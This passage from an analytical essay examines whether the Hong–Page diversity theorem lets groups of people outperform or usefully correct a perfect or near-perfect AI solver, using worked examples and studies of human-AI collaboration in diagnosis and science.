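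Coverage also helps to explain why random groups regain their advantage on smooth circles when longer distances become available. At a smoothing factor of 8, the best agents win with distances up to 12, but random groups win once the maximum is 24. As a rough rule, random groups lead when the longest distance is at least three times the smoothing factor. A larger pool contains more distances, and the best agents leave more of them unused because they all favor the same few. Each agent still has only three distances, so no agent can take advantage of the larger pool alone.

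The results also depend on how the group works together. In what Grim and colleagues call a tournament, all the members search from the same point at once, and the group moves to the best solution anyone has found. Hong and Page said their findings did not seem to depend on how the group worked together, but on smoother circles they do, because tournaments strongly favor random groups when the maximum distance is above about 10. Larger group sizes also favor random selection, while in groups of three the best agents do better at most settings.

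### Giving ability something to do

In *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving* (2021), Reijula and Kuorikoski gave the task a hidden structure by adding a staircase of rising values to the random circle. Agents could climb it only with the right combination of distances. One staircase alternates between steps of 5 and 12, so an agent with both distances can follow it upward, while the others get stuck on the random points in between.

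When the staircase used three distances, the best agents generally beat the random groups. Their lead shrank as the groups grew and disappeared in groups of more than about ten, where the random groups again had nearly every distance. The best agents did particularly well in small groups on staircases with few distances. Random groups had a slight advantage when both the group and the number of distances were large.

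This is the fairest of the three tests, because an agent's score now depends partly on whether its method suits the problem. It suggests that the best agents need help mainly when a task requires more tools than any of them has. Each has only three distances, so they soon reach that limit. A much more capable agent might never reach it, and then the random group's advantage on complicated staircases would not apply to it.

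Reijula and Kuorikoski also tried an older Hong and Page model that looks more like a real decision. A solution is a series of 20 yes-or-no choices, and each of an agent's tools reverses certain choices. Neither type of group did systematically better when the searches began at random places and the agents' tools came in varying order. The best agents clearly won when the group started from the same place and used the tools in the same order as in the individual tests. They had already solved that exact problem, and their success did not carry over to a new starting point.

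In this model, using the same tool twice undoes its effect, so an agent with four tools can reach at most 16 of the roughly one million solutions, which limits what variety can add. Reijula and Kuorikoski conclude that neither model reliably supports the claim that diversity beats ability, though they think the claim may well be true in many real situations.

### Groups that include both

The choice between a group of the best agents and a random group is somewhat artificial, because a real organization can mix the two. Holman and colleagues tested mixed groups of nine. On the original random circle, groups with up to three of the best agents did about as well as entirely random ones. Beyond that, replacing each additional random agent with one of the best made the group worse, and a group of only the best came last. A group chosen to cover as many distances as possible came first. This supports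 Landemore's view that diversity itself improves a group's performance, and that a group can improve even as its average member gets worse.

The ranking changes on smoother circles, where a group with even one expert beat the group with the greatest possible diversity at most of the settings tested. When the agents worked as a relay, the best groups were mostly experts, with one or two random members. Holman and colleagues take this to mean that the model doesn't support democracy without qualification. It isn't quite an argument for excluding non-experts either, although Romaniega thinks the theorem, properly applied, would support a version of epistocracy.

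The mixed groups come closest to the case of a much abler agent working with people. Their results suggest that on problems with some structure, a group first needs at least one member who is good at them, and a few members who think differently can then add something. How much they can add depends on how much the able members miss. The experts here score only around 0.76, so they miss a great deal.

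In *Ability and Diversity of Skills* (2023), Geller and Misiurewicz built a simpler model in which ability can vary as much as one likes. They wanted to avoid what they call the main deficiency of Hong and Page's model, that a team of the best agents consists basically of clones. Each agent has a strength between 0 and 1 in each of several skills, and that strength is its chance of making progress with the skill. A problem is harder if fewer skills help solve it.

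Suppose there are 20 skills and two agents, each with a strength of 1/2 in two of them. If they have the same two skills, the team has a strength of 3/4 in both. If they share no skills, it has a strength of 1/2 in four. On a problem where only one skill is useful, and it is equally likely to be any of the 20, the first team makes progress 7.5 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. Diversity therefore helps, as it does for Hong and Page. But making either agent more able, with no other change, also improves the team's chances at every level of difficulty. If one agent has full strength in all 20 skills, the team always makes progress, whatever the other agent's skills.

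## A solver that always, or almost always, finds the best solution

In Geller and Misiurewicz's model, a partner can add nothing to an agent with full strength in every skill. The Hong–Page model allows a similar agent, such as a superintelligence that never fails. This perfect solver, P, stops at the global optimum x* wherever it starts, so φ(x) = x* for every x in X.

### Adding a perfect solver to the pool

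P satisfies both rules for agents. Because it always ends at x*, the best solution, it never ends at a worse solution than the one it started from, and running it again doesn't change the result. We can therefore add P to any pool that satisfies the theorem's assumptions and check which assumptions still hold.

The uniqueness assumption still holds. Ability is an average over all starting points, each of which has a positive probability, and x* is the only solution that scores 1. So an agent's ability is 1 only if it reaches x* from every starting point, and P is the only function that does so. Two AI systems with completely different inner workings would count as the same type of agent if both always found x*, since agents are distinguished in the model only by where their searches end.

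P satisfies the diversity assumption by itself, because it moves away from every solution except x*. The assumption would hold even if every other agent in the pool never moved. Only a perfect solver can do this alone. An agent never moves away from its own stopping points, so if it moves away from everything except x*, then x* is its only stopping point and all its searches end there. The group in Thompson's counterexample moves back and forth between two equally good solutions, and adding P would take it from either one to the best.

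The remaining assumption, difficulty, is false because P never fails. The last step of Hong and Page's proof then breaks down, because ε, the best agent's shortfall from a perfect score, is zero.

No group can beat P, because P scores 1 and no solution scores more than 1. The failure of the theorem's assumptions doesn't prove this, because they are sufficient for a diverse group to win but not necessary. The circle simulation, for example, violates the diversity assumption, and random groups still win there.

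The theorem's conclusion is also now false. The theorem says that, with probability one, there are group sizes at which the random group beats the group of the best. But the first agent in the larger draw is P with positive probability, equal to P's share of the population. Every group of the best from that draw then contains P, whatever its size. Since a group can get stuck only where all its members stop, and P stops only at x*, each of these groups scores 1. No random group can beat that score, so the conclusion cannot hold with probability one.

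By the same reasoning, a group that combines P with people always ends at x*, whoever the people are and whatever order they take turns in. Adding people to P therefore can't make the result worse or better.

### Matching a perfect solver

A group can still tie with P. In Romaniega's four-solution example, agents 1 and 2 together reach the best solution from every start, just as P does. Under the theorem's assumptions, any random group does the same once it is large enough. So if these assumptions hold for people, a large assembly is as good as a perfect solver.

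This tie helps democrats somewhat, because an advocate of AI rule who accepts the model can't claim that P would decide better than such an assembly, only that it would need fewer participants. But Landemore claims that democracy is likely to decide better than any non-democratic procedure, and a tie doesn't support that. The tie also depends on the least believable consequence of the assumptions, that a large enough group always finds the best solution.

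Landemore could instead leave P out of the pool and apply the theorem only to people. The theorem still holds, since its assumptions concern only the agents in the pool, but both groups it compares now consist of people. If somebody proved that varied teams of chess players beat teams of grandmasters, we would learn nothing about how either team would do against a computer. The only part of the proof that bears on P is the lemma that large random groups approach a score of 1, which gives them at most a tie with P.

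A perfect solver for the circle simulation is easy to program. Thompson points out that the best algorithm "simply checks the value of the function V at every point". If this algorithm is added to Hong and Page's pool of 1,320 agents, the ten best agents include it and score about 99.95 as a group. A random group of ten includes it less than 1 percent of the time, so the average for random groups rises only from 94.53 to about 94.57. The best group therefore goes from two points behind the random groups to more than five points ahead.

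Thompson takes the existence of such a simple algorithm as a sign that the problem is contrived. Hong and Page could fairly answer that the circle represents problems with too many solutions for anyone to check, such as the design of an engine. But then their result depends on the limits of the agents in the pool, and a superintelligence might not have those limits.

### A solver that fails once in a hundred times

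Now replace P with S, a near-perfect solver. Let p be the probability that S starts somewhere from which it fails to reach x*. Let d be its average loss in those cases, meaning 1 minus the average score of the solutions where it gets stuck. S scores 1 from everywhere else, so

ability(S) = (1 − p) · 1 + p · (1 − d) = 1 − p·d.

S therefore falls short of 1 by p·d on average. No group can score more than 1, so no group, however large or diverse, can beat S by more than p·d. If S fails from 1 percent of starting points and loses 0.2 on average when it does, its ability is 0.998 and help could add at most 0.002. The random groups of ten on the original circle beat the best agents by about two points out of 100, ten times as much.

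Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive a similar limit for a person and an AI who each answer a yes-or-no question and state how confident they are. If their errors are independent, the largest possible gain is the better member's error rate multiplied by a factor below 1. The factor is doubtful, because their formula makes it one half even when the partner's answers carry no information. But the better member's error rate is still a safe upper limit, since a team can't remove more errors than that member makes. Guo and colleagues also exclude discussions in which the members come up with new answers, which is the kind of teamwork the Hong–Page model covers.

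Because S sometimes fails, the difficulty assumption holds again, and the theorem applies if the other assumptions hold too. For the diversity assumption, the people in the pool only need to be able to improve on the solutions where S gets stuck, since S moves away from all the others. If S gets stuck at only one solution, even a tiny improvement on it is enough. S can continue from the improved solution, and because it never accepts a lower score, it can't return to where it was stuck, so it ends at x*.

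Finding a suitable helper may take many random draws. Suppose that S is already in the group and that one type of person can repair all of its failures. If each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of producing this type, the chance that n draws all miss it is 0.99ⁿ. It takes 299 draws to have a 95 percent chance of including a helper. Twenty draws have an 18 percent chance, so if S's shortfall is 0.002, they would raise the average score by less than 0.0004.

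| What it takes to repair S | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| One type, 1 person in 100 | 299 |
| Ten different types, each 1 person in 100 | about 525 |
| One type, 1 person in 1,000 | 2,995 |

An assembly of 500, the largest group size Landemore compares, would almost certainly include a helper of the most common kind but probably not one of the rarest kind. An entire electorate would include every kind, but Landemore accepts that it may be too large to deliberate together.

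Group size also explains most of the puzzle in Page's footnote about a best solver that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. Page remarks there that the random group will not win, which contradicts the theorem if taken as a general statement. Suppose there are 1,000 solutions, each equally likely to be the starting point, with scores that rise evenly from 0.001 to 1. The best solver, S, gets stuck only at the solution that scores 0.8, so it succeeds from 99.9 percent of starting points. The only other type of agent can move from that solution to the best one but can do nothing else. Each type makes up half the population. A group of ten agents drawn at random includes both types 99.8 percent of the time, and it then always scores 1, while ten copies of S average 0.9998.

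On average, however, the random group of ten does slightly worse than the copies. About one time in 1,000 it consists entirely of helpers, who score only about 0.5 without S, which lowers its average to 0.9995. With 12 members, the random group wins on average too. Page's remark is therefore wrong for large groups but can be right for small ones. It is more convincing when S is rare. If S were a single system among 1,000 different people, a random group of ten would nearly always exclude it, and could win only if the group were almost perfect without S.

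### Adding people to the solver or replacing it

A small change to Romaniega's four-solution example shows how people can help a strong solver and what they can't do without it. In the original, agent 1 moves from A to B and gets stuck there. Let S be the same agent with one improvement, so that it moves from A straight to D. The other two agents, h and k, are unchanged and represent two people. All four starting points are equally likely.

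| Start | V | S | h | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | D | B | A |
| B | 1/2 | B | B | C |
| C | 3/4 | D | C | C |
| D | 1 | D | D | D |
| **Ability** | | 0.875 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |

S fails only when it starts at B, where it loses 1/2, so p is 1/4, d is 1/2, and help can add at most 0.125. Person h can only move from A to B, and person k can only move from B to C. Together they end at C unless they start at D, and their joint score is 0.8125. When all three work together, k moves from B to C, S continues from C to D, and the group scores 1.

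This pool satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions, so a large enough random group beats a group of copies of S, but only if it includes S. Without S, the people score at most 0.8125, which is less than S scores alone. In Romaniega's original example, the best agent lacked S's one improvement and scored only 0.75, so the same two people beat it without its help.

So the theorem supports adding people to S, but not replacing S with people. The random group in the theorem can contain the best agent, and here it has to. This is easy to miss because "a random group against a group of the best" sounds like a contest between two separate sets of people. Landemore's argument, however, is about assemblies of citizens. To outperform a solver with an ability of 0.998, the citizens would have to score more than 0.998 without its help.

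If the diversity assumption held among the people without S, a large enough group of them would reach the best solution every time. In the example it doesn't hold, because only S can move on from C. The pool satisfies the assumption only because it includes S. Anyone who uses the theorem to defend rule by citizens over rule by S therefore has to show that the citizens satisfy the assumption without S.

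The example also shows how little a helper's own ability matters. Persons h and k have the same ability, yet k raises the score of S by 0.125 and h adds nothing. Person h is useful to k, who can't get away from A alone, but useless to S, which can. Hong and Page write at the end of their 2004 paper that a person's expected contribution depends on who else is working on the problem. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) proves a related result for predictions. Accuracy alone does not guarantee that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, because their joint performance also depends on how far their errors coincide.

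Landemore would say that not knowing in advance who will turn out to be k is a reason to include everyone. That is a fair argument for consulting many people, provided that some of them can do what k does. But k doesn't have to be a person. In the theorem, the benefit comes from differences between problem solvers, whether or not they are citizens. A second AI system would therefore help S just as much if it got stuck in different places, but another copy of S would not.

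The order of work also matters unless the solver is perfect. Suppose S and h work without k and start at A. If S goes first, it reaches D. If h goes first, h makes a small improvement by moving to B, the one place where S gets stuck. Their joint score is then 0.75 instead of 0.875, even though neither of them made any solution worse. Adding people to S is safe in the model only if S finishes its own search before they begin, or if the group includes somebody like k.

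### When help makes the result worse

Once S has finished, more people can't hurt in the model, but real advisers sometimes talk a decision-maker out of the right answer. Let r be the share of the failures of S that people repair completely, and q the share of its successes that they spoil, at an average cost of c. The net gain from including them is

p·r·d − (1 − p)·q·c.

Suppose again that p = 0.01, and that spoiling a right answer is as bad as a failure. Even people who repair every failure then do more harm than good if they spoil more than 1 in 99 of the right answers. This limit is stricter for a better solver, falling to 1 in 999 if S fails only once in 1,000 times.

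Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this risk is hard to avoid. They consider agents that give probabilities for yes-or-no questions, and they assume that every agent is calibrated. When a calibrated agent gives "yes" a 70 percent chance, for example, the answer is "yes" 70 percent of the time. A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule for turning the agents' probabilities into a single answer, such as averaging them, taking a majority vote or trusting the most confident agent. They call a strategy reliable if it never does worse, in any possible setting, than the least accurate agent would do alone. They show that the only strategies that meet even this weak requirement always follow the same agent, except when another agent is completely certain or the chosen agent is exactly undecided.

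An agent who is right 95 percent of the time overall may be right much less often when another agent disagrees. Suppose a person is 95 percent sure of the answer in each of 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50 of them, while S is right 99 percent of the time and is wrong in ten other cases. They disagree 60 times, and S is right in 50 of those. If the person overruled S every time, the person would correct ten errors and introduce 50, so being 95 percent sure is a poor reason to overrule S.

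Complete certainty is different, because a calibrated agent who is certain is always right, even when others disagree. Peng and colleagues suggest a form of collaboration in which one party makes the decisions and the other only corrects obvious mistakes. Persons h and k in effect work this way, since they move only when the new solution is better and so never overrule S wrongly. The theorem's favorable conclusion about adding people depends on this assumption. Peng and colleagues' result doesn't rule out more ambitious teamwork, because a team with a record of who was right when its members disagreed can learn whom to trust in which cases.

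*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds a reason why the problem could grow as AI improves. In its model, a person receives advice from an AI and treats it as independent evidence even where it overlaps with what they already know, an error called correlation neglect. The assisted person does better than either the person or the AI alone only while the AI's capability is below a threshold. Above it, the person's misuse of the advice does more harm than their own knowledge does good, so it is better to use the AI alone. The threshold is lower when the person's knowledge overlaps more with the AI's.

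The threshold comes from giving a biased person the final decision. The Hong–Page model has no such threshold short of perfection, because S keeps its own result unless somebody finds a better one. A solver at 0.998 can still gain up to 0.002. In both models, people have less to offer as the solver improves, but including them eventually does harm only when a biased person makes the final decision.

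### Rare failures with large costs

A gain of 0.002 can matter a great deal, because V runs from 0 to 1 whatever is at stake. Suppose a government has to respond to an epidemic, where the best response would save everyone, the worst would let ten million people die, and the number of deaths rises evenly as the score falls. A shortfall of 0.002 then means 20,000 deaths on average. Almost any amount of consultation would be worth it if it prevented those deaths.

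An average also doesn't show how bad the individual failures are. A solver that loses 0.2 from one starting point in 100 has the same ability, 0.998, as a solver that loses everything from one starting point in 500. The difference may not matter to a company that can discard its bad engine designs, but it matters a great deal to a country if a score of 0 means nuclear war, because later successes can't make up for it.

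A solver with a 1 in 500 chance of total failure on each decision has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 500 independent decisions. If people caught nine out of ten such failures in time, the chance would fall to just under 10 percent. Yet they would raise ability, measured as the average score, by only 0.0018. The theorem compares groups by this average, which doesn't show whether help makes many decisions slightly better or prevents a single disaster.

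The failure rate depends on ν, the probability distribution over starting points, which Hong and Page hold fixed. A solver could have an excellent record in ordinary times because it seldom starts from the places where it gets stuck, but in a crisis it might start from them much more often. If p rose from 1 percent to 20 percent while d stayed at 0.2, the shortfall would rise from 0.002 to 0.04. An enemy who knew where the solver fails would also have good reason to create those situations.

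Landemore makes a similar argument against human epistocracies. She expects them to run into problems eventually for which they need the people they excluded. Romaniega quotes her as writing, "Even if the probability is low, the expected cost might still be huge." He replies that nobody knows whether the additional people will help or get in the way. He also finds no proof that an epistocracy's superiority is bound to disappear over time.

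Whether Landemore or Romaniega is right about S depends largely on how much harm a mistaken intervention does. Suppose that S fails completely in one decision out of 500 and that people catch half of these failures. If a false alarm merely causes a delay that is one-hundredth as bad as a total failure, the people are worth including as long as they stop fewer than about one in ten good decisions, and Landemore's argument is strong. But a false alarm can be as bad as a total failure, for example when a city doesn't evacuate before a flood because its citizens wrongly distrust the warning. The people are then worth including only if they stop fewer than about one in 1,000 good decisions, and Romaniega's reply is strong.

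This is a good reason to let people delay a decision or demand a second look when they suspect a disaster. It is a weaker reason to let them make every decision themselves, because they would then also be responsible for the 499 decisions out of 500 that S gets right. People may well be better at noticing a catastrophic proposal than one that is slightly worse than the best. But r, the share of failures they can repair, still limits how much they can help, and if r is zero, they can't help at all, however high the stakes.

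## A solver that errs but that people cannot correct

If everyone gets stuck wherever a solver does, people cannot correct any of its failures. This can happen even with a solver that fails quite often. In that case the difficulty assumption holds, but the diversity assumption fails.

### When correction is impossible

Let F be the set of all stopping points of a solver S other than the global optimum x*. As in the repaired theorem, no two solutions have the same score, so anyone who moves away from a solution improves on it. People cannot correct S if

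h(x) = x for every person h and every x in F.

If F is empty, S is a perfect solver. Otherwise, let x be any element of F. Neither S nor any person moves away from x, so the diversity assumption is false. The difficulty assumption still holds, because none of them reaches x* from x.

The diversity assumption fails if there is even one solution at which everyone gets stuck. The condition above is stronger because it covers every solution in F, so people can't improve on anything S produces. Adding more people doesn't help, because the probability that n random agents are all stuck at x is 1 here for every n, whereas in Hong and Page's proof it shrinks toward zero as n grows.

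If the solver were perfect, Landemore could leave it out of the pool and apply the theorem to people alone. She can't do that here, because the people violate the diversity assumption even without S. If they satisfied it, someone could improve on any solution short of the best, so people could correct any imperfect solver. S can therefore be uncorrectable only if there are solutions short of the best that no person can improve, and S gets stuck only at those.

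Shared blind spots are plausible, since without them a large enough group of people would always find the best solution. It is less obvious that a system would get stuck only at those blind spots. Testing makes this more likely, because if developers fix every error that human testers notice, only the errors the testers missed remain. But the system could still make obvious mistakes on new problems, so testing doesn't guarantee that it gets stuck only where people do.

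### Ability and correctability

A solver's shortfall is the most that any help could add, but people may not be able to supply that help. In the example with S, h and k, S gets stuck only at B and has an ability of 0.875. Person k can move from B to C, so k can correct S. Without k, only h is left, and h can only move from A to B, so no one can correct S even though its ability is still 0.875.

A weaker solver, U, moves from A and B to C and gets stuck there. Its ability is 0.8125. With k's help, S scores 1, but k cannot correct U because k also gets stuck at C, so U still scores 0.8125.

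The meetings in New Haven illustrate this. If a planner had proposed solar lamps for the bridge but no way to pay for them, the meeting could have corrected it, because a participant thought of the federal stimulus funds. A less capable planner might have proposed only better police patrols, and if nobody at the meeting could have thought of anything better, nobody could have corrected it. That wouldn't make it a good planner, but the theorem would give no reason to expect the meeting to improve on its plan.

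### Diversity inside one system

The Hong–Page model allows one agent to combine the heuristics of many. On the circle, for example, an agent could check all 12 distances instead of three. It would stop only at a point higher than each of the next 12. The full pool of 1,320 agents would stop at exactly the same points, because together its members also check every distance from 1 to 12. Nobody in the pool could correct this agent, although it would usually miss the best solution.

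If the agent always moves to the nearest higher point within 12 steps, its expected score is about 95.3, slightly above the scores of Hong and Page's random groups.

The same reasoning applies to any problem. If a system can improve a solution whenever some person can, it gets stuck only where everyone gets stuck. A language model trained on the writings of millions of people might come close to this on some problems. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) suggests that a single model combines so much shared knowledge that further models add little, but it also finds that groups of scientists are more diverse than groups of models. A model also can't have learned what nobody wrote down, which may include the wiring under a particular bridge.

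Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that some AI systems already reason rather like a group. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, on 8,262 problems. They used another language model as a judge to identify signs of conversation in the reasoning. They also compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same size without this kind of reasoning. After adjusting for the length of the text, they found that R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than V3 to ask questions and then answer them, and 21.3 points more likely to change perspective. In one chemistry problem, the judge model identified five different voices, including a skeptic who rechecked the assumptions.

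To test whether this helps, Kim and colleagues used a puzzle in which the player combines numbers such as 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach a target such as 32. In a smaller model derived from R1, they amplified an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and the reasoning contained more changes of perspective and more disagreement. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent.

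They also trained small models on the puzzle, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Questions and disagreements became more common, though neither was directly rewarded. One model that had first been trained on dialogues between several characters reached 40 percent accuracy after 150 training steps. The same model reached about 18 percent when first trained on monologues with correct solutions to the same problems.

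This is decent evidence that variety inside a single system can improve its results, at least for small models on simple tasks. It is weaker evidence about correctability. Amplifying the surprise feature also made the model check its work more often, so diversity may not explain the whole gain. The voices also come from one network and could share its blind spots. In Hong and Page's terms, adding voices doesn't help if they all get stuck in the same places.

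### What a second run adds

The model's assumption that a second run adds nothing is as unrealistic for AI systems as it is for people. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same problem can produce different answers.

Suppose S is stuck at x and each new run has a probability q of finding an improvement. If the runs are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which has the same form as Hong and Page's bound for a random group. With q at 5 percent, 59 runs have a 95 percent chance of finding an improvement. If q is positive at every solution except the best, S can do by itself what the diversity assumption requires of a whole population. Copies of S then do better than S alone, so the proof no longer works. People are needed only where q is zero or so small that S would take too long.

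Real systems gain from repeated attempts, but less than this calculation suggests. *CurveShift* (2026) reports that older models solved 3.8 percent of hard tasks in one attempt and 7.0 percent within ten, while a simulation with independent attempts predicted 19.6 percent. Newer models solved 27.6 percent in a single attempt.

*Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) suggests that the gain is small because separate runs of one model tend to follow the same likely lines of reasoning and repeat similar failures. Its remedy is to plan different approaches in advance and assign one to each run.

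Finding a better answer also isn't enough if nobody can recognize it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, distinguish between producing a correct answer at least once and selecting it. The chance of producing one rises with every run. But if the system selects its most common answer and that answer is wrong, further runs make it more likely to select the wrong answer. The Hong–Page model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone recognizes an improvement. Without that assumption, adding people has the same limit as adding runs, because an assembly can't benefit from a citizen's better idea if it can't tell that the idea is better.

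A system can also continue from its own earlier answers. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, tried this with OpenAI's o3-mini on mathematics competition problems. One long chain of reasoning gave 76.9 percent accuracy, and repeatedly revising a single answer gave 81.5 percent. Writing several drafts at once, condensing them and revising from there gave 86.7 percent. However, *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) notes that continued reasoning can stop improving results or even make them worse.

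Developers can also combine different systems. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) finds that two different agents do at least as well as 16 identical ones. In *TUMIX* (2025), replacing repeated runs of one agent with 15 different agents improved results for the same number of runs. Yet *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that combining six answers from the best of six models beat combining one answer from each, by 65.7 to 59.1 on a test of following instructions. The other five models were worse, and including them lowered the average quality. These results are compatible if variety helps mainly when a group's members are about equally good, as they are in Hong and Page's simulation.

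Some evidence suggests that AI systems are bad at staying diverse. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a language model talk to one another for up to 1,000 rounds. The vocabulary kept growing, but the range of meanings narrowed. None of 13 remedies, including mixing models from different companies, reliably widened it again. Human discussions of the same topics on Reddit ranged more widely. The models had no problem to solve and no score to improve, so the results don't show that a group of AI systems would get stuck on an actual problem, but they are a reason to doubt that adding more AI systems would be enough to cover every approach people might take.

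### Where the search starts

People who can't improve on any of S's stopping points can still affect which one it reaches. Hong and Page point out that how a group works together affects which of its members' shared stopping points the group reaches. Person h lowers S's score by going first, but a different person can raise a different solver's score in the same way.

The table shows two solvers, S and T, each paired with one person. Solver S and person h are the same as before. Solver T moves from A to B rather than to D, and person j's only move is from A to C. All four starting points are again equally likely.

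| Start | V | S | h | T | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | D | B | B | C |
| B | 1/2 | B | B | B | B |
| C | 3/4 | D | C | D | C |
| D | 1 | D | D | D | D |
| **Ability** | | 0.875 | 0.6875 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both solvers get stuck only at B, and neither person can move from there, so the people cannot correct either solver. The people add nothing if the solvers go first, but if the people go first, the results change in opposite directions.

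| Pair | Solver first | Person first |
|---|---|---|
| S and h | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| T and j | 0.75 | 0.875 |

The whole difference comes from starting at A. As before, h moves to B, where S gets stuck. Person j instead moves to C, and T continues from there to D. T alone would have gone from A to B and stayed there.

Person j is also as able as T. If C scored 0.8 instead of 0.75, j's ability would be 0.775 and T's would still be 0.75. So a person can be more able than a solver and still be unable to correct it.

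Neither pair can score more than 0.875 in any order, because a search that starts at B never leaves it. In general, the unavoidable loss is

Σ ν(x) · (1 − V(x)), summed over every x in F,

which here is 1/4 · 1/2 = 0.125. S loses no more than this by itself, so going first can only leave its result unchanged or make it worse. T loses another 0.125 because it also ends at B when it starts at A, and this is the part that j can prevent. People who can't correct a solver can therefore help it only from starting points where it would move and still end up short of the best solution.

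Suppose the residents of New Haven had improved the police patrol schedule before they asked an AI system for help. The system might have perfected the schedule and stopped, even if it would have proposed lamps when given the original problem. Another system might have proposed only patrols until somebody mentioned lighting. In both cases the residents might have been unable to improve the final plan, but their first suggestion would have determined which plan they got.

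Starting points affect real systems too. Madaan and colleagues found that models' accuracy fell sharply when they were given only incorrect drafts to continue from, and rose when they were given only correct ones. Accuracy fell more for o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers take as a sign that Gemini was better at checking its own work. The correct drafts already contained the answer, so the rise is weak evidence about whether a merely promising start would help. The fall more closely resembles what happens to S when h goes first.

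A simple safeguard in the model is to run the solver twice, once from the original starting point and once from wherever the person ends up, and keep the better result. This gives 0.875 for both pairs and can never do worse than the solver alone. It works only if somebody can tell which result is better and can try both before acting on either.

But a solver that can run more than once can try other starting points without help. T reaches D from two of the four starting points, so the chance that ten random starts all miss it is less than 1 in 1,000. In a problem with millions of solutions, most random starts may be useless, and people who know a promising place to begin could save a lot of searching. To choose well, they would need to know where the solver tends to end up from different starting points, which is different from knowing how to improve its answers. They could learn this from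 a record of earlier runs even if they didn't understand the answers, as long as someone could judge afterward how well each one had worked.

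## Whether people still improve on stronger AI systems

The mathematics limits how much people can add to a stronger solver, but it doesn't determine what share of its failures they repair (r) or what share of its successes they spoil (q). To measure these shares, researchers must compare the team with the AI alone. Many studies only compare doctors who have an AI with doctors who don't. This comparison tests whether the AI helps doctors, so it doesn't show whether the doctors improve on the AI's own performance.

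### Crowds of people and crowds of models

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* gave the same task to 25 language models and 73 scientists (13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students). They had to predict which features of an academic paper are associated with a discussion of racial or gender inequality in its title or abstract, and in which direction. The features included the share of female authors and whether the paper appeared in a social science journal. The predictions covered both single features and pairs of features. The correct answers came from a statistical analysis of a large sample of papers. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with that analysis, and random guessing would score 0.

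| Task | Average person | Average model | 73 people combined | 25 models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs of features | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

The people's combined predictions beat the models' on both single-feature tasks, although only the difference on race was statistically significant. People still did better when the researchers compared crowds of equal size, so their advantage did not come from outnumbering the models 73 to 25. Their predictions were also 86 percent more varied on average than the models'.

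The single-feature tasks resemble Hong and Page's simulation, where the individuals are nearly equal in ability and the more varied group wins. On pairs of features for race, however, the average model was three times as accurate as the average person. Combining predictions raised the people's score by 0.22 and the models' by 0.13, but the people had started so far behind that all 73 of them together still scored lower than the average single model.

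This is evidence about combining predictions, which Landemore treats as a separate argument from the problem-solving theorem. Nobody in the study built on anyone else's answer. The researchers did not test a mixed team, though they suggest that one strong AI with several people might do better than either kind of crowd.

People and models shared some blind spots. Only 6 of the 98 contributors named the share of Asian authors as a predictor of whether a paper discusses gender inequality, although it was one of the strongest. On the same topic, everyone who picked the combination of female authors and social science journals predicted the relationship in the wrong direction. Discussion among those contributors would not have corrected this error unless one of them had changed their mind for another reason.

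### Adding physicians' answers to an AI's

The best evidence that people can correct an AI's mistakes comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written case descriptions from an online platform for medical professionals, where physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for them. The researchers gave the same descriptions to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

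They then combined the lists by formula. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The formula gave more weight to sources that had been more accurate on a separate set of cases. The physicians and the models never saw one another's answers.

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding one physician's list of diagnoses to a model's list still improved accuracy for all five, though least for the best model. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician named it 30 to 38 percent of the time, and a group of five physicians did so 55 to 65 percent of the time.

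These percentages are upper limits on r, because a physician who names the right diagnosis repairs the failure only if the formula then ranks that diagnosis high enough. They are still impressive for people who were usually less accurate than the models. Medical students, who were less accurate than the physicians, also improved the models. This supports Landemore's claim that less able people can contribute something that abler ones lack. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, a trade-press report on a 2025 paper by Lam and colleagues, describes a similar benefit from giving models the pooled opinions of clinicians.

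But these models dated from 2023 and 2024 and missed at least a third of the diagnoses, which left people many errors to correct. The platform's editors may also favor instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues expect a smaller improvement in ordinary practice. The best model gained least, which fits the mathematics, but five models are too few to predict the gain for a much better one.

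### Physicians who make the final decision

In hospitals, a physician usually reads the AI's suggestion and then decides, rather than combining the two opinions by formula. In trials of this arrangement, the team usually does no better than the AI alone.

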